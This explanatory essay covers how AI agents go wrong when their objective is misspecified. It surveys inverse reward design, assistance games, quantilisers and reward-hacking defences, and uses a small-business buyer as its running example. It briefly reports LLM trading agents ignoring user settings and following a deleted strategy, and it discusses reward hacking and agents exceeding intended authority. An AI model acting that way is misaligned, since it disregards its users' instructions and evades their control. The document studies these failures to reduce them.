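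The way the prompt displayed contracts also influenced the agents' choices, although no user had asked for that. The prompt listed the three contracts that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three with the most trading. The contracts ranked third and fourth among the risers were practically alike, but only the third was listed. Being listed made an agent about 1.75 times as likely to choose a contract (interval 1.49 to 2.06). This is the study's strongest evidence of cause and effect, because most of its other comparisons are between users who chose their own settings and may have differed in other ways.

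Neither system showed any skill at predicting prices. In the first, the median account lost about half its value, and 16% of accounts made a profit. In the second, agents won 41% of their trades over a four-day comparison, while ordinary traders on the same exchange won 50%. Automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, but none of the 16 exit rules the researchers tested would have made the agents profitable. The simulated accounts also paid no funding charges and always traded at the displayed price, so real losses would probably have been larger.

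The operators design controls around models, so they have an interest in showing that these controls matter. They have less reason to exaggerate their agents' losses, and they list three earlier findings they had to retract.

The two systems handled conflicts between a slider and the written strategy in opposite ways. In the first, agents generally followed the sliders. Those with the lowest activity setting traded on 1.5% of their turns, and insistent instructions to trade more raised this only to about 4%. In the second, agents often ignored the frequency slider if the text called for more trading. Both systems had the same five sliders, so a user who moved from one to the other could not tell that the same settings now had a different effect. Deleting an instruction did not always stop an agent from following it. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer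 in its settings, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

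## What reduces the harm of a wrong objective?

A buyer's request for a stable business under $1 million is evidence of what they want, but an agent that simply maximises a score treats it as a complete definition. Treating the request as evidence gives an agent a reason to be careful with companies the buyer probably wasn't thinking about.

### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method. It assumes that people write objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind. Suppose our buyer was thinking of a dozen companies on a local broker's list, all with many customers. An objective that ignores customers would pick the same company from that list as one that penalises dependence on a single customer. So the buyer's failure to mention customers is no evidence that they don't matter.

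Let w̃ be the weights the buyer stated, w the weights that reflect what they really want, and M the situation they had in mind. Then

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the agent's prior. φ̃ denotes the features of the option that w̃ would select in M, so w·φ̃ is that option's true value. A higher β means the agent assumes the buyer is better at writing objectives. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every objective the buyer could have written.

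Suppose there are only two possible objectives. One ignores customers, and the other subtracts 0.5 from the score of any company with a single customer. The agent starts by giving each a 50% chance of being what the buyer wants. Both select the same company from the broker's list, so the probability stays at 50%. But suppose the list had included a single-customer company that scored 0.8 before any penalty, and the best of the others scored 0.6. With β at 5, a buyer who didn't mind single-customer companies would have left customers out of the request 73% of the time, and a buyer who did mind would have done so 18% of the time. Since the request left them out, the agent would be 80% sure that the buyer doesn't mind.

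Now the agent finds the laundry, which scores 0.8 but could be worth only 0.3. The best alternative scores 0.6. If the agent is 50% sure of the laundry's score, the laundry's expected value is 0.55, so the agent recommends the alternative. If it is 80% sure, the expected value is 0.70, so it recommends the laundry. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious rule, which compares options by their value under the worst plausible weights. Under this rule, the agent rejects the laundry in both cases because its worst-case value is 0.3.

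"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated robot whose designer had thought about dirt and grass but not lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when its sensors identified the terrain directly. It was less reliable when the designer's objective relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava.

The cautious rule also makes the agent avoid good surprises. If no company on the broker's list owned its building, the agent might reject one that does. The method works only if the objectives the agent considers include the true one, or something close to it. If the agent has no data on customers, it can't consider an objective that penalises dependence on a single customer.

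Asking the user a well-chosen question can reveal a preference that their request left out. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a traveller, Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her agent's weights on stops and price until it picks the right flight, a $7 daytime nonstop, and doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. The agent later buys her one. Under the paper's method, she would have been asked to choose between two objectives, one that selects an $8 daytime flight and one that selects a $6 overnight flight. Neither is her favourite, but choosing the first reveals that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

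In simulations, asking users as few as five small questions led to better choices in new situations than a single stated objective did. The simulated users answered exactly as the method assumes, so real people would probably need to answer more. Our buyer's agent could ask the buyer to choose between the laundry and a company that earns slightly less from 40 customers.

### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, an AI assistant keeps learning about a person's goal while it works. The two act in the same environment and share a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the situation s, the person's action aᴴ, the assistant's action aᴿ and the goal θ. Only the person knows θ, so the assistant benefits from finding out more when it is unsure. Merely appearing helpful gains it nothing, because the reward depends on the goal and not on the person's approval. Developers can train an assistant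 this way only in a simulation, where they know θ.

Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, it built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert.

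The assistant had seen many similar houses in training, whereas the agent may know little about what first-time business buyers come to value. The assistant also needed a good model of how people behave, which Laidlaw and colleagues based partly on recordings of five people. Models that assumed near-perfect play were bad at predicting real players' actions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with another model playing the role of the user, but they haven't tried it.

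An assistant that infers goals can also become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with two possible block structures. For the structure the person wants, the only useful next step is to put a block at the side. For the other structure, a block at the side and a block on top are equally useful. The robot assumes that people choose at random among the useful steps, so if it starts with a probability b for the right structure and sees a block placed at the side, it updates to

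2b / (1 + b).

This is below one half whenever b is below one third. So if the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong structure, it will finish that structure whichever step the person takes.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume people choose steps partly to inform it. Somebody who wanted the other structure would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot can infer the right structure from a block at the side. They prove that this works in games where one action can distinguish every goal, and confirm it in simulation. A buyer can also type "no, that's wrong", which the person in the example can't do. But an agent that learns mainly from clicks could have the same problem, because people with very different goals may open the same listing.

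*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to cooperate over many rounds. In the long run, they earn at least a fixed fraction of the reward that the best joint strategy would have earned. This could help an agent that orders groceries every week, but probably not our buyer, who will buy only one company.

### If the agent misunderstands the user

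All these methods infer what people want from what they do or write, so they need a model that connects the two. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny error in this model can cause a very large error in the inferred objective. The proof relies on a contrived case in which a person's behaviour differs from the model in exactly the actions the agent observes.

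They also prove a more reassuring result. If θ̃ is the inferred objective and θ* the true one, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising the weight on earnings makes a buyer less likely to choose company A, raising it further can't make A attractive again. Under this assumption, a better model of the user guarantees a smaller limit on the error. Simulations with several common biases, and a test based on real people's play in a simple game, agreed with the reassuring result.

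*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that an agent inferred preferences much less accurately when it assumed that short-sighted people were rational apart from random mistakes. Identifying the type of bias often helped a lot, even if the agent misjudged its strength. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the user was still learning which options were good, and an assistant that ignored this almost always left the user worse off than having no assistant. This is worrying for a first-time buyer, whose early choices may reflect ignorance more than taste.

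*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume the user has a utility function to find. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that some people's values don't produce a ranking, a better model of behaviour won't help.

### Optimising less

An agent can also limit the damage without knowing what is wrong with its objective. The simplest way is *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend this to several criteria. The user describes an acceptable region, called an aspiration set, instead of something to maximise. For example, someone who wants ten apples or oranges at no more than €1 each could specify

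{(o, a, c): o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10},

where o and a are the numbers of oranges and apples and c is the total cost. If the goal is achievable and the agent's model of the environment is correct, their algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall in this region. The agent can use its remaining freedom to choose cautious actions. But the guarantee covers only averages, so an even chance of buying no fruit or 20 pieces would also satisfy it. An average is little comfort to somebody buying one company.

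The laundry meets every written criterion, so it would also be in our buyer's acceptable region. But its extraordinarily flat revenue would no longer put it first, so the agent would be less likely to choose it.

A *quantiliser* puts a number on this kind of protection. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed it in work that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The agent starts with a base distribution D, such as the choices a sensible person might make. It ranks these options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to D. It therefore chooses any option at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution would:

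Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q.

If C(x) is a cost that the score leaves out and is never negative, it follows that

E_Q[C] ≤ E_D[C]/q.

Picking from the top 10% can therefore multiply the expected hidden harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. This limit is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe.

Suppose our buyer's agent has 10,000 listings and its base distribution gives each the same probability. Ten have a hidden flaw like the laundry's, which would cost the buyer $400,000. The table shows what the buyer gives up for protection if, as in the earlier example, true values and errors are equally variable. The second column leaves out the cost of hidden flaws.

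| How the agent chooses | Expected true value | Highest possible chance of a flawed company | Highest expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2.72 | 100% | $400,000 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 1.88 | 10% | $40,000 |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 1.24 | 1% | $4,000 |
| Random pick from all listings | 0 | 0.1% | $400 |

Choosing from the top 1% keeps more than two-thirds of the benefit of searching and removes at least nine-tenths of the worst-case hidden cost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common hidden flaws are, which the buyer doesn't know.

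*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses when a quantiliser's guarantee holds. If the score never understates the true value, and overstates it by at most k on average under the base distribution, the quantiliser's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q, where q is the top-scoring fraction of the base distribution that it samples from. If the score can understate the true value without limit, quantilisers lose their advantage, and either imitating people or maximising the score offers a better guarantee. In tests on three simple video games, quantilisers beat agents that maximised a faulty score in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

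MIRI adds that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top 10% of actions three times in a row, a harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely. An agent that trades every day would soon lose any useful protection.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect this kind of limit to be worth the lost performance, because it makes an agent worse at everything, including harmless planning. As an alternative, the report describes training agents without rewarding them for distant outcomes, which gives them less reason to develop elaborate schemes. The objection to limits is strongest for general-purpose assistants that do millions of small tasks. Someone buying a single company with borrowed money has much better reasons to accept a lower average result.

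### Pessimistic scores and ensembles

An agent can instead be cautious only where its scores are unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses the adjusted score

r̂ − λα,

where r̂ is the reward model's score, α measures how unusual an answer is, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the share of correct answers when the agent picks from 512 candidates.

| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Most typical answer |
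|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The researchers trained the measure of unusualness only on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the agent did best when it ignored the reward model. A penalty can therefore reduce the damage from a bad score without improving the score itself.

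Another method is to average the scores of several models, called an ensemble. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why this reduces reward hacking. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models but not errors they share. If none of five models takes customers into account, all five will give the laundry a high score. Pessimism could help here if companies with one customer are unusual in the data, but it would also lower the score of an excellent company unlike any the buyer has considered.

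### Limits enforced in software

Ordinary software can easily block some mistakes. For example, a program can check each order before it reaches a broker. This check doesn't depend on the language model following an instruction, but it has to run where the agent can't edit it. By contrast, making trading agents restate their risks did not lead them to take smaller positions.

Few developers consistently enforce limits outside the model. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined agents that trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Of the 22 systems that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before a trade, and only four enforced a maximum loss. A cap on the size of an order may not cap the loss, because someone who sells an option can lose many times what they were paid for it.

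Software can enforce a limit if it can calculate the relevant figure from reliable data before the agent acts.

| Software can enforce | Software can check only a proxy | Software cannot enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum price or total spending | "Keep my risk moderate" | "Be fair to the seller" |
| Maximum leverage | "No more than 30 hours a week" | "Find something I'd be proud to own" |
| Which accounts the agent can use | "Don't reveal my budget" | "Don't buy from someone hiding a problem" |
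| Approval before any payment | "Only stable companies" | "Stop if I'd disapprove" |

A software filter can block messages that contain the buyer's maximum price, but the agent could still reveal it by saying that $840,000 is "comfortably affordable". An agent with a cap of $10,000 per order could place 50 orders, so limits must also apply to totals. A software limit also enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one, so it works best for spending and permissions and is a poor way to express preferences that the buyer might trade off.

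### Shortlists that help the buyer correct the objective

If the agent returns several companies, the buyer can react to the differences between them. The five highest scorers may be nearly identical, so the agent should choose companies that would rank first under different plausible weights. In the earlier example, A ranks first when the weight on earnings is low, then C and then B as it rises, so a list of these three includes the top company whatever that weight is.

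The agent can also describe what the user gains and gives up with each step up the list. Moving from A to C brings in $60,000 more a year for 15 more hours a week, and moving from C to B brings in $80,000 more for another 20 hours. Both work out at about $77 an hour. The steps differ mainly in revenue variation, which rises by five percentage points in the first and ten in the second. This choice is much easier to discuss than whether the weight on earnings should be 0.46 or 0.50.

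A varied list also protects against flaws the agent doesn't know about. If ten of the top 100 companies are flawed, five drawn at random from the 100 will almost never all be flawed, but the five highest-scoring ones might be. The buyer still has to recognise the bad ones, so the list should include important facts that the objective ignores, such as the largest customer's share of revenue.

Whether people notice such errors is less certain. Participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study were impressed by how well the assistant learned from corrections, since it removed similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones. But they knew which house they were building, and a misplaced block is easy to see. Saracay and colleagues' simulated shoppers sometimes overlooked the right product on a list. Neither study tested whether real buyers would spot a company with a hidden flaw. Buyers would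 probably miss the flaw if the list showed only the criteria they wrote, because the laundry does well on all of them.

### What investment-advice rules require

The law already deals with a version of this problem when an adviser recommends an investment. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest applies to brokers who recommend securities to retail customers. A broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given its risks, rewards and costs. The customer's profile includes:

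- age, tax status, other investments, and financial situation and needs
- investment objectives, experience and time horizon
- need for ready cash, and tolerance for risk
- anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation.

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, uses the same list in its suitability rule, Rule 2111. That rule now applies to recommendations that Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover.

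The European Union's MiFID II directive requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to assess suitability by asking about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and investment objectives, including ability to bear losses and risk tolerance. A firm that can't get the necessary information must not make a recommendation. Most search agents are less strict and guess when information is missing.

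Regulators have mostly applied these rules to AI rather than creating separate ones. The EU's delegated regulation under MiFID II makes a firm fully responsible for suitability even if it uses an automated system, and the European Securities and Markets Authority repeated in 2024 that firms remain responsible when they use AI. FINRA said the same year that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that AI agents may exceed the authority their users intended, and that badly designed reward functions could lead agents to harm investors.

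Whether a search agent falls under these rules depends on who provides it and what it recommends. A broker's agent that tells a customer to buy a particular fund almost certainly does, but a general assistant from a technology company is a harder case. In the US, a business that charges for advice about securities may count as an investment adviser, which must act in the client's interest. The law exempts publishers of impersonal advice, but an agent that tailors its answer to one person's savings looks more like an adviser than a publisher. In the EU, the main test is whether the firm makes a personal recommendation about a financial instrument.

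The suitability rules would probably do little to protect our buyer. Buying a laundry's machines, lease and contracts is not normally a securities transaction. Buying all the shares in the company that owns them can be one under American law, but the rules would still apply only if a regulated firm recommended the purchase. So no rule would normally require the agent to ask how the buyer would cope if the hospital left.

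### Matching remedies to errors

The remedies work at different stages between what the buyer wants and what the agent does.

| Where the error enters | What can help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own wishes | Explanations and examples before the search | Preferences that change after the purchase |
| The stated request | Questions, inverse reward design, a varied shortlist | Criteria that neither the buyer nor the agent considers |
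| The written objective | Aspiration sets, quantilisers, showing the trade-offs | Qualities that no available data measure |
| The estimated scores | Shrinkage, trial counts, pessimism, ensembles | False information that every source repeats |
| The search and its actions | Wider sources, software limits, approval before payment | Companies that nobody advertises |

Even all of these together might not reveal that the laundry's manager plans to leave when her father sells. No listing mentions it, and her father may not know. An agent that considers the manager important can recommend that the buyer speak to her before signing, but she may not have decided yet or may not want to say.
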